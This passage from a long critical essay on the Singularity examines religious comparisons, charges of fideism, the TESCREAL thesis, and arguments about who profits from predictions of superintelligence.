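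Carrico is also right that choices decide outcomes, but an outcome can depend on choices and still be likely. Whether a country holds its next election depends on the decisions of thousands of officials, yet people can predict quite safely that it will take place. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist who argued with Carrico in 2009, called superintelligence and the other aims "seemingly inevitable" as long as civilisation keeps progressing and avoids destroying itself or falling under a fundamentalist dictatorship. Carrico focused on the word "inevitable". Anissimov's conditions make his claim more modest than that word suggests, but they leave out the important possibility that voters in a healthy democracy might decide not to build a superintelligent machine.

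Carrico's premise about trends is too strong. In the same essay, he writes that the average global temperature is rising and that wealth has been concentrating at the top for more than a generation. These are trends, and he clearly means them as descriptions. He could answer that climate scientists and economists have models to support them, but then he would be objecting only to trends without models. That objection works much better against Kurzweil's milestones than against the argument from returns to research, which has a model, even if its numbers are uncertain.

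Carrico also makes a forecast. He wrote in 2013 that if the assumptions of AI's advocates are as wrong as they seem, people should no more expect Moore's law to produce a superintelligent AI "any time soon" than expect a growing pile of sand or abacuses to produce one.

Since then, companies have used enormous amounts of text and computing power to train neural networks that write software and do some of the work of AI research. Carrico was right that cheaper chips would not be enough, because researchers also had to invent new methods and investors had to spend huge sums. But his comparison with sand suggests that the chips would hardly matter, and without cheaper chips nobody could have afforded these systems. Altman thinks the Singularity is already here, while Chan and colleagues think that even an intelligence explosion has yet to start. "Any time soon" gives no date, so nobody can say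 exactly when Carrico's forecast expires. He had once mocked Henry Ford for this kind of vagueness. In 1929 Ford wrote that aeroplanes, radio and films would "soon" bring the world to a complete understanding, and then that a United States of the World would "ultimately" come.

A reader named Justin Waters pointed out in a 2015 comment on Carrico's post *Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell* (Carrico, 2015) that Carrico had made a prediction himself when he wrote that "the Big Database" frames people in advance for eventual prosecution. Carrico answered that he had been describing the present and what it implied. A defender of the intelligence explosion can give the same answer, because AI systems already help to develop their successors.

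### Does the translation scheme fit?

Some of Carrico's targets do talk the way he says they do. *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012) quotes Kurzweil telling a film-maker that God does not exist "yet". The same post quotes the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, who wrote that "Gods will exist in the future".

However, the pairs in Carrico's scheme are looser than they look. He lists "Friendly AI", the project to build a superintelligence that is good to people, under omniscience, although benevolence is the more obvious match. A machine that can make anything sounds more like omnipotence than benevolence. If the items could be paired in several ways, the resemblance is weak evidence that theology explains their appeal.

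A commenter on *superlative summary* (2007) also rejected the left-hand column. The commenter argued that fears about computer viruses and fears about a superintelligent machine are not even psychologically related, because a virus isn't an agent. The commenter also wrote that the intelligence explosion, a stretch of rapid positive feedback, "just doesn't seem transcendental to me". This is a good reply, because a person can estimate the returns to research without hoping for or fearing anything godlike.

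Anissimov accepted the list, writing that he openly embraced superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as goals. Carrico replied that if Anissimov only meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, practically everyone already agreed with him and nobody needed a movement. But if Anissimov meant something at odds with those practices, Carrico argued, he couldn't claim the support of science.

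Some positions fall between these options. Someone might want a large research programme to slow ageing, which would extend existing medicine and about which people disagree. Anissimov's own claims were fairly measured in places. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* quotes him as saying that superintelligence could take "decades, or possibly longer", with no guarantee that anyone now alive would see it. The list is still in use. *Superintelligence, Superlongevity and Superhappiness* (Pearce, 2026), a transhumanist manifesto, replaces abundance with happiness.

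In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed that superlative thinking is nonsensical and harmful, but denied that transhumanism depends on it. He had already objected to what he called Carrico's "faith in human finitude". In his experience, neither limits nor the lack of them had ever been absolute, so he saw no reason to expect an absolute limit. Cannon also believes in a God who keeps gaining knowledge and power, so he would hardly consider a resemblance to theology an objection.

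Carrico is more persuasive when he leaves the scheme aside and argues about the claims, as in his reply on the IEET page to Prisco's "Defense of Superlativity". Prisco reasoned that nothing is supernatural, so our bodies and minds are machines, and that he is "the information encoded in my brain". He expected engineers to be able to upload minds by the end of this century or during the next. He didn't expect to live that long, so he had signed up to have his body frozen because he thought any finite chance was better than none.

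Carrico replied that a machine is something somebody devised, and plenty of natural things are not machines. By calling the body a machine, Prisco had slipped in the idea that someone could devise a better one. Carrico added that information always needs a physical carrier, so it is unclear what it would mean for a self to "migrate" from a brain to a computer. These are serious objections to uploading, but they are unrelated to omnipotence. They also don't count against superintelligence, since a machine could outperform people without containing anyone's self.

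### Effects on present decisions

Prisco denied that his distant hopes affected his politics. In comments Carrico reprinted in *Superlative Church* (2007), Prisco said that the Robot God had nothing to do with health care or network security, because the timescales were so different. Carrico thought this was naive. He pointed to word processors that "correct" things their users meant to write, and followed Lanier in blaming programmers who are already imagining a machine with real judgement. He also mentioned disputes over whether public money for nanotechnology should go to present-day work with very small materials or to more fantastic projects.

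Prisco answered that he hated automatic correction and always switched it off, even though he was confident that real AI would come relatively soon. One person's preference is weak evidence, but Carrico's example is also weak, since programmers might add automatic correction because most people make typing errors. The nanotechnology case is stronger, because the definition of a word can decide who gets a grant.

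Prisco also compared Carrico's attitude to that of political groups that exclude gay people, since both would shut someone out over a preference unrelated to politics. He said he was not comparing how much people suffered. Carrico, who describes himself as a "queergeek", called the comparison wildly inappropriate. He said he was describing general tendencies, not the intentions of individuals. He argued that people can sincerely support democracy and still weaken it if they identify so closely with one future that they hear disagreement as persecution. Prisco's good intentions don't answer that argument, but Carrico needs evidence of effects to support it, and he mostly offers readings of texts.

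At least some people who expect superabundance do think about politics. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) predicts a world with more than enough for everyone, but warns that the few people who control the most advanced AI systems could be as dangerous as the systems themselves. This is close to Lewis's warning about who holds "Man's power".

Another commenter on *Superlative Church* complained that Carrico had never explained why the transhumanists' predictions were wrong. A supporter replied that Carrico had never said the predictions couldn't come true, only that they didn't deserve such fervent belief. In practice Carrico relied heavily on expert opinion. He wrote in 2009 that no serious scientists or policymakers shared the transhumanists' interest in superintelligence.

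Carrico could not write that today, because Hinton and Bengio now take the intelligence explosion seriously and governments discuss superintelligence openly. People who accept the hypothesis will attribute this change to the evidence. Carrico could say that the mainstream has adopted the extreme version of its own ideas, as he had always said it might be tempted to.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shares Carrico's complaint about religious language. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says he dislikes it when heads of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and calls it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". He also believes that most people underestimate how much good powerful AI could do.

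## The comparison with religion

Critics compared the Singularity with religion long before Amodei complained about prophets at AI companies. They often treat three separate claims as one: that the Singularity has the same structure as Christian belief about the end of the world, that it descends from that belief, and that people accept it on faith. Any of these could be true without the others. A novelist who had never read the Bible could invent a story with the same structure as the Book of Revelation, and a physicist could take an idea from a theologian and then find good evidence for it.

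### The structure of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the fullest case that ideas about the Singularity share a structure with religious belief. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he names three elements of early Jewish and Christian belief about the end times: people feel alienated from the world, want a heavenly world to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics, mainly those by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, and developed the comparison in a 2010 book with the same main title.

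Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four features from the book: a universe divided into mind and body, alienation because biological minds learn slowly and die, a glorious new world of computation, and people who escape death by uploading their minds into machines. Kurzweil has most of these features, but Good has almost none:

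| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism | God fights the forces of evil | The mind matters and the body limits it | None |
| Alienation | Good people suffer in an evil world | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die | He feared for human survival but didn't complain about the body |
| New world | God sets up a purified kingdom | Intelligence spreads until the universe "wakes up" | None described |
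| Transformed people | The saved receive glorified bodies | People merge with machines or upload their minds | None |

Some details of Kurzweil's work fit the comparison with religion even better. According to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), Kurzweil and Moravec both expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them so closely that the copy counts as the original person. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. He is also nearly as sure of the outcome he predicts as the ancient writers who thought God had fixed theirs in advance.

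The two kinds of dualism are less alike than Geraci suggests. In the ancient texts the struggle is moral, and it ends with God defeating evil. Kurzweil's books have no wicked people to punish and nobody to judge them. Geraci has replaced a division between good and evil with one between mind and body.

Geraci and Robinson mention Good only for his early claim about an intelligence explosion. In the passage Chalmers quotes, Good says that human intelligence would be "left far behind", not that people would rise with the machines. Geraci's label therefore suits a group of popular science books that began with Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988, but not the argument that Chalmers and the economists later developed.

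In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia instead likens singularitarians to the Gnostics, members of early religious movements who thought that a lesser god had botched the material world and that people could escape it through secret knowledge. The comparison works well for uploading, which also promises to free the mind from a defective body, but less well for Kurzweil's last epoch, in which intelligence takes over matter and improves it.

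Ganascia's choice of Gnosticism also weakens the case for any one comparison. The Gnostics wanted to leave the material world behind, while the Book of Revelation ends with a new heaven and a new earth. If the Singularity resembles both, the resemblance must be fairly loose.

### Lines of descent

Critics who say the idea of the Singularity descends from Christianity need to show how it was passed on, ideally through people who read or knew one another. The usual candidate is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard expected human minds to join in a worldwide network and evolve towards an "Omega Point", where they would unite with God.

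Meghan O'Gieblyn, an American essayist, traces transhumanism back to Teilhard in a 2017 essay for *The Guardian* and in her book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021). She had studied at a Bible college and lost her faith before she read Kurzweil, and she found in his books many of the hopes she had given up. Her experience is good evidence of why Kurzweil appeals to some readers, but it can't show where he got his ideas.

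There is some direct evidence that later thinkers drew on Teilhard. He was a friend of the British biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. The physicist Frank Tipler later borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for his own theory, in which computers at the end of the universe bring back the dead. Stephens reports that the philosopher Eric Steinhart considers much Singularity thought indebted to Teilhard, whose descriptions of intelligence spreading into the cosmos closely resemble Kurzweil's.

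However, Huxley was an atheist with his own views on evolution, and two writers can describe similar futures without one copying the other. Teilhard's influence on Tipler is well documented, but the case for his influence on Kurzweil rests mostly on the similarity of their ideas.

In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), first published in German in 2004, the German scholar of religion Oliver Krüger traces hopes of digital immortality not only to Christian ideas about the end of history but also to the Enlightenment's belief in progress, theories of evolution and the study of entropy. He notes that the word "transhuman" goes back to Dante's *Paradiso*, but he doesn't classify the movement as a religion. His account seems more plausible than one that traces the idea to a single source, though it also implies that each source had less influence.

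The best-documented history of the idea that machines could outdo people is secular. In *Erewhon* (1872), the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines and imagined them evolving past humans. According to Stephens, Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in 1951 when he discussed machines overtaking human intelligence. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. This history includes a citation and a close working relationship, which is more than anyone has found between Teilhard and Kurzweil.

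Geraci's argument relies less on individual readers than on a whole culture. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he writes that the salvation promised by science has its roots in Christian theology. This claim is hard to test, because nearly every idea in Europe and America developed among people who knew Christian stories.

Geraci's comparison with Japan comes closest to testing his claim that religion affects how people imagine robots. In Shinto, a spiritual power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first brought in industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Japanese writers could therefore connect robots with the sacred without expecting anyone to leave their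 body or the world to end. Geraci has good grounds for his claim, but the Japanese example is little evidence for or against the intelligence explosion, which is a claim about research and doesn't depend on how people feel about robots.

### The charge of fideism

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who also builds AI systems, argues that belief in the Singularity has no evidence behind it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, set out the argument in outline, and published a longer version with Paul Bello in 2012 in the book of essays that Eden co-edited. The argument has four steps:

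1. The claim that the Singularity will come within a century is "weighty", because it would be a profound event, and "unseen", because it hasn't happened. The longer version adds that it is remote in time.
2. People can hold such a belief on one of three principles. Rationalists require a proof or a good argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists think they ought to believe without evidence or even against it.
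3. The abstract arguments for the Singularity fail, and what we can perceive counts against it. A bright toddler uses language far better than any computer.
4. People who believe in the Singularity are therefore fideists.

They add that fideism has had serious defenders in religion, such as Søren Kierkegaard, but that it has no place in science or engineering. In the longer version, they say they aren't predicting the Singularity won't happen.

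The longer version attacks Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. It argues that if human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can, however much time it has, then no program on an ordinary computer would ever match a human being. Nobody has proved that human minds lack this ability, so Chalmers's premise isn't certain.

Vinge replied in the same book. He agreed that pure rationalism is useless for discussing the Singularity, but said that it isn't much use for anything outside mathematics. He argued that people planning for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs that would favour one of them. He didn't mind if some entrepreneurs had a little faith, because without it there would be fewer innovations, though also fewer failures. He also answered the complaint that nobody had said what superhuman intelligence would be. His example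 was a program that passes the Turing test and runs much faster than a person thinks.

Michael Anissimov, whose reply followed Vinge's, asked what reason there was to think that brains can do more than computers. He suspected that the authors had started from the intuition that humans are special and then looked for arguments to support it.

Anissimov's question is fair, but "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" has a bigger problem. Showing that a premise is uncertain doesn't show that it is improbable, and Chalmers never claimed certainty. An insurer sets a premium for a burglary it hasn't seen and can't prove will happen, but nobody would call that an act of faith. The paper does allow for a moderate rationalism that asks for an "evident" argument and not a proof. By that standard, it would need to show that the evidence for human-level AI is poor, and a bare possibility about what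 brains can compute doesn't show this.

The argument also stretches its own definition of "fideist", someone who thinks people should believe without evidence. A singularitarian who thinks there is good evidence may be badly mistaken about it without being a fideist. Yudkowsky rejects fideism. He told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that you can't rightly be 99% sure of anything without enough evidence, whether about global warming or the supply of milk at a supermarket.

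The toddler example was good in 2011. Since then, companies have built chatbots that talk fluently on almost any subject, so the same kind of observation is now evidence for human-level AI instead of against it. This shows that evidence can bear on the question, though it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion will follow.

Popular Science's 2014 article *The End Is A.I* makes a similar charge. It notes that two founders of AI research made predictions that failed: Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI by 1978. The article concludes that believers in the Singularity bridge the missing steps by "hand-waving", which it also calls faith. The failed dates are a good reason to distrust new ones. But the article also quotes the novelist Ramez Naam, who said that engineers were building only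 specialised systems and were not moving towards general AI "in anyway". That was a reasonable description of Deep Blue and its successors, but it doesn't fit a chatbot that can write both poems and computer programs.

Critics therefore have to make the charge of faith against particular people, by showing that someone's confidence stays the same whatever happens or goes well beyond the arguments they give. Kurzweil's talk of destiny is open to the second criticism.

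### "Rapture of the nerds"

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, in which Christ will suddenly carry true believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Critics mock the Singularity by calling it "the rapture of the nerds". People usually credit the phrase to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, whose *The Cassini Division* (1998) includes the version "the Rapture for nerds". It may be older, since nobody seems to have established who used it first.

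The joke fits Vinge's own fiction. As Stephens recounts, a few people in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) wake from suspended animation after some fifty million years to find that everyone else has vanished. They consider ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens as explanations. One of them argues that calling it an extinction is absurd, because humanity went through a Singularity and became something the survivors can't understand. The survivors resemble the people left behind after the Rapture, except that they never learn for sure whether the others were saved or massacred.

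MacLeod takes up that uncertainty. In *The Cassini Division*, some people have uploaded themselves and become powerful beings on Jupiter. The narrator belongs to a socialist society that has to decide how to deal with them. She thinks they are only programs imitating minds and is ready to destroy them. MacLeod shows that her certainty could be as dangerous as the uploaders' hopes, because if she is wrong, she will be committing genocide.

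Moravec expected that antisocial software would sell badly and that companies would soon stop making it. In *Accelerando* (2005), by the British novelist Charles Stross, selfish machines dominate the world after the Singularity, and some of them use uploaded human minds as currency, as Geraci describes it. In Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), people can back up their minds, so murder is only an inconvenience, but they still fight over who gets to run the rides at a Disney park. Both novelists accept the technology for the sake of the story, but they don't assume it will make people or machines better.

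Stross and Doctorow used the joke as the title of a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). Its hero, Huw, dislikes technology and serves on a jury that decides which inventions people on Earth may use. The novel thus lets people refuse new technology, which in Kurzweil's books simply arrives.

Stephens concludes that these writers treat the Singularity as a flexible metaphor rather than dogma. Doctorow is similarly modest, saying in an article reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation that his Singularity stories have the same relation to futurism "as romance novels do to love". Geraci thinks such stories spread the idea anyway, because they make uploading familiar even when it goes wrong. That may be true of some readers, but those who know the idea from Stross have also read some of the best objections to it.

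### Nuclear war and other real dangers

Defenders reply that a resemblance to religion is weak evidence against a claim. MIRI responded in much the same way when Cegłowski spoke of "Religion 2.0". The campaign against smallpox, for example, promised to rid the world of an ancient evil forever, which sounds like prophecy, but in 1980 the World Health Organization announced that it had succeeded.

Nuclear war is a harder case for critics, because it could end civilisation within hours. Geraci and Robinson note that people now use "apocalypse" for nuclear war as well as for divine judgement, and Geraci writes that conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties that show up in American religion and popular culture. In his bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey matched a coming nuclear war to biblical prophecies. Cold War leaders also spoke of a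 struggle between good and evil, so on that point their language was closer to the ancient texts than Kurzweil's books are. The danger was still real, and anyone who dismissed it in 1970 as a retelling of Armageddon would have been wrong, even though they may have been right about Lindsey's readers.

The fear of nuclear war lacks the other half of Geraci's pattern, however. Few of the people who feared it expected a paradise afterwards, and none expected to gain a better body. Predictions about AI include both halves. The fear that people will lose control of powerful machines resembles the fear of nuclear war, while the hope of uploading and resurrection resembles the hope of heaven.

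Defenders can reply that most people who worry about AI don't promise salvation. Chan and colleagues ask governments for ways to slow an intelligence explosion, whereas in Revelation the outcome is certain and no treaty could change it. This reply is weaker for those who fear AI but also hope for something close to paradise if developers get it right. Geraci and Robinson report that Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, sees the same anxiety behind both the hope and the despair.

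Critics can fairly answer with a strong objection that has nothing to do with religion: nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while nobody has seen an intelligence explosion.

The many failed predictions of the end of the world are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay on the Social Science Research Council's website, Thelot (2026) describes a dream in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the body. Thelot also sets the warnings of AI "doomers" beside a list of dates on which people expected the apocalypse. Such a list could hardly include a correct prediction, since nobody would be left to read it. The failed predictions show that people often believe in the end of the world for bad reasons, but they can't show how likely a new kind of danger is.

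The comparison with religion still helps identify which parts of a forecast need checking. People may too easily accept a prediction that matches what they have always hoped for. Good's feedback loop passes this check fairly well because people can measure the returns to research, but the resurrection of the dead fails it because nobody knows how to recover a mind that has left only letters and photographs.

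### Openly religious talk about AI

Some people now talk about AI in religious terms. Mother Jones (2026) describes a group of Christian investors and executives, including Peter Thiel, Katherine Boyle and Trae Stephens, who argue that progress is a moral good and that Christians have a duty to embrace technology. Will Manidis, a Christian entrepreneur, complained to the magazine that the industry lacks a "coherent apologetic", meaning a reasoned defence of the kind theologians write for unbelievers.

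On the other side, the British writer Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, argues in *Against the Machine* (2025) that technology is a half-conscious being hostile to Christianity. The comparison of Boyle's view of technology to a "Christlike messiah" is Mother Jones's own, and the magazine is critical of both camps.

These Christians already have a religion, so AI isn't a substitute for one. They disagree about AI as sharply as secular people do, and each side finds support in the same faith. This suggests that their existing views of AI shape how they fit it into Christianity. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, suspects that the association is one of convenience, giving the rich a meaning for their wealth and Christianity a more luxurious image.

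The Turing Church comes closer to a new religion. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, it wants to use technology to create God, and it has a Discord server and a newsletter but no altar or steeple. Connell Vaughan uses the term "GPTheology" for the habit of treating ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles. That habit concerns machines people use now, and someone could consult a chatbot as an oracle without having heard of the Singularity.

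Reporters sometimes count too much as religious language. The National Catholic Reporter includes among its examples a remark that religion "will be in trouble if we create other beings", which is a prediction about religion, not an expression of faith. Singler describes a real tension in some online communities, whose members are openly atheist and hope to perfect human reason but return to religious stories and images.

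### The Swiss survey

SRF also reported that 45% of Swiss internet users believe in a future superintelligence. The figure comes from *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology* (2025), for which Latzer, Festic and colleagues surveyed 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over between June and August 2025. They asked whether people agreed that there will be general-purpose AI applications "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life", which they call artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 45% agreed, 28% disagreed and 27% didn't know. The margin of error is about three percentage points.

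Among those who agreed, 59% expected such AI within five years, which is about 27% of everyone surveyed. Michael Latzer, who led the project, counts this expectation as a sign of transhumanist belief. But the question doesn't cover the Singularity, self-improving machines or life after death. It also doesn't measure how sure people are or why they agree. A person might agree after using a chatbot at work, reading Kurzweil or seeing a film.

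The other answers fit badly with a faith in salvation. Asked how such AI would affect humanity if it existed, 60% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one. Even if everyone in that 17% also expected the AI to arrive, they would make up only 38% of the people who did. Only 8% of all respondents thought that "convergent" technologies, which combine computing with fields such as biotechnology, could solve almost all of society's problems.

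Among people who used generative AI at least once a month, 55% expected AI that outperforms humans, compared with 38% of others. Using the systems may have persuaded them, or enthusiasts may be more likely to use the systems, and one survey isn't enough to determine which. Among those who expected such AI, regular users were slightly less likely to think it would come within five years.

In *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, Latzer argues that digital technology now does much of what religion used to do, such as giving life meaning and offering experiences beyond the everyday. Like Carrico, he sees transhumanists claiming powers that people once reserved for gods. In *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert* (2026), he calls techno-religion an "invisible" religion whose believers often don't know they have it.

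In the survey, Latzer and colleagues looked for signs of this religion in everyday life. They found that 25% of users begin and end the day with their favourite digital services, which could include people who just set a phone alarm and check the weather. They also found that 23% sometimes feel that a higher, inexplicable power controls the suggestions they receive, down from 30% in 2023. That answer sounds religious, though some people may only have meant that they don't understand the algorithm. If people can belong to a religion without knowing it, and a daily routine counts as a sign of it, almost no answer could show that someone doesn't belong.

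A better survey would ask several questions and separate hopes from fears. It would then distinguish someone who expects machines to surpass us and dreads it from someone who hopes to live forever inside one. *Who Believes in Homo Deus?* tested a questionnaire of this kind on 300 Germans and Austrians, using three stories about the human future that it calls liberal, dystopic and radical.

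## Who benefits from the prediction

O'Gieblyn and Latzer explain the appeal of the Singularity by what it gives to believers. Other critics say the prediction benefits the people who promote it because it attracts investment, keeps regulation light, draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and gives authority to the few experts who claim to understand the danger.

Critics who point out that some people profit from the idea of the Singularity also have to explain how the profit sustains the idea. People can profit from a prediction without causing it, as plywood sellers do from storm warnings. Promoters might spread a prediction they don't believe. Or they might sincerely believe it, while investors favour the founders with the grandest forecasts, so the public mostly hears from those founders. Critics often don't say which explanation they mean.

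### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for that website. It covers seven movements:

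- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, an early form of transhumanism whose followers hoped to settle space and become "posthuman".
- Singularitarianism.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form is close to extropianism.
- Rationalism, here meaning the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good.
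- Longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in April 2024 in the journal First Monday, in an issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They claim that these movements descend from eugenics. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also argue that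 the old attitudes survive, citing discriminatory statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, notorious for his writing on race and intelligence.

They claim that these ideologies drive AI companies' race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though many people working on it don't hold them. Jaiswal reports that current and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel and Altman, have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. Besides gaining investment, the companies can escape accountability by presenting themselves as safety organisations protecting humanity while selling products that nobody can test properly, because nobody has defined what the products are for. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm to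 marginalised groups.

The link to Huxley is real, but descent from eugenics doesn't show that an idea is wrong. Galton also invented regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. Gebru and Torres also need to show that eugenic attitudes still affect what companies build. The statements they quote are better evidence for this than the history is, but showing that such attitudes are typical of these movements would require comparing them with other groups of rich, educated people. Their strongest argument is about testing, and it doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but a system sold as able to do anything has no such specification to test against.

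Billionaires may also give to these movements because they believe in them. If so, their gifts show that belief leads to investment rather than the hope of investment leading to belief.

### Objections to the grouping

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay for a magazine close to effective altruism, accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange, though Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, and Andreessen thinks that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both think that citizens should vote for their leaders.

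Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share these assumptions as if they shared a creed. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Andreessen did once call himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, as Truthdig noted, but people often adopt their critics' labels as a joke.

Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many living people, and Torres fears that longtermists will sacrifice people on such grounds. Brennan replies that philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that large funders in effective altruism divide their money between present and future people. Those who worry about AI mostly expect the danger within decades, so their concern doesn't rest on a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone who thinks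 AI might kill everyone in thirty years has reason to worry even if they don't care about people who will live in a million years. The two sides disagree here about a forecast, and the history of the people making it can't settle whether it is correct.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further on the IEET's blog, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines philosophies with incompatible tenets. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers the idea highly polemical and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder. But Lazar's point about history is serious, because the founders of AI research were already trying to build machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, before almost all the movements in the acronym existed.

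Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that these movements helped start the companies now leading the race. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted the opposite, so his case fits badly with the idea that people make these predictions because they benefit from them.

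### Salvation for the rich

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley billionaires. He thinks it attracts them because it treats every problem as one that technology can solve, promises endless growth, and offers to free them from all limits, including moral ones. The benefit he alleges is therefore partly financial and partly a clear conscience, since someone who believes that his company will save humanity needn't worry much about how it affects the people around it.

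Becker relies on interviews and checks the promises against science. On Mars, for example, settlers would face poisonous soil, strong radiation and air too thin to breathe. His book is more useful than a study of motives alone because it gives reasons to think some of the promises are false. His case is stronger on space than on AI, where he points out that exponential trends end but doesn't establish how soon.

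Andrew Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that companies develop general AI to establish "corporate sovereignty", in which the business corporation becomes the highest authority over social life. He defines the Singularity as the complete merger of human consciousness with technology. In his account, executives who achieved this could keep their wealth and power forever, without having to pass them on to the next generation.

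Davis cites several projects as evidence. The head of Google's investment arm founded a company in 2013 to "solve" death. Thiel has supported seasteading, which means building artificial islands outside any government's territory. Google co-founder Larry Page has paid for research into privately owned city-states. Davis also mentions Google barges that could stay in international waters for years. Google described the first barge as a place to show people new technology and soon abandoned the project.

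These projects show that some very rich men want to live longer and be less bound by governments, but not that companies develop AI for that purpose. Davis would need evidence that the desire for immortality affects how companies spend their research money, such as a company that passed up profitable work on chatbots to work on uploading minds. His definition also limits his argument, because it applies to Kurzweil but not to Good.

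Davis asks who would get to become immortal, a question Kurzweil's admirers tend to avoid. The question matters even if Davis is wrong about why companies develop AI.

### The politics of superintelligence

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by James O'Sullivan, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI executives follow a formula. In his account, they warn of extinction, which makes them seem indispensable, and they race to build the dangerous machine, which justifies unlimited resources. They also claim that only they are responsible enough to build it, which keeps voters out of the decision.

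On investment, O'Sullivan points to Microsoft's $13 billion stake in OpenAI and to company valuations that earnings didn't justify. He thinks investors overlook ordinary business measures when a company claims to be making humanity's last invention. Investors may also have expected chatbots to sell well, and he doesn't try to separate the two motives.

O'Sullivan's best evidence about motives is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The episode shows that Microsoft and the staff could defeat a board that was supposed to put the mission first. But the board members who lost had little to gain by dismissing Altman, so the crisis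 also suggests that some people at the top of the company were not acting for profit.

O'Sullivan's evidence on regulation weakens his argument. He says that the story of superintelligence requires "minimal regulation", but then complains that governments have focused on powerful future systems. His main American example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, the same companies that he says benefit from the story. President Trump had revoked the order almost eleven months before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan's complaint makes more sense as one about priorities, that officials write rules for hypothetical systems while laws on workplace surveillance fall behind.

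He describes how software in Amazon's warehouses sets workers' routes and monitors their breaks, and how content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch videos of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He says these present harms receive only a fraction of the attention and money that go to preventing an AI catastrophe, but he gives no figures for either.

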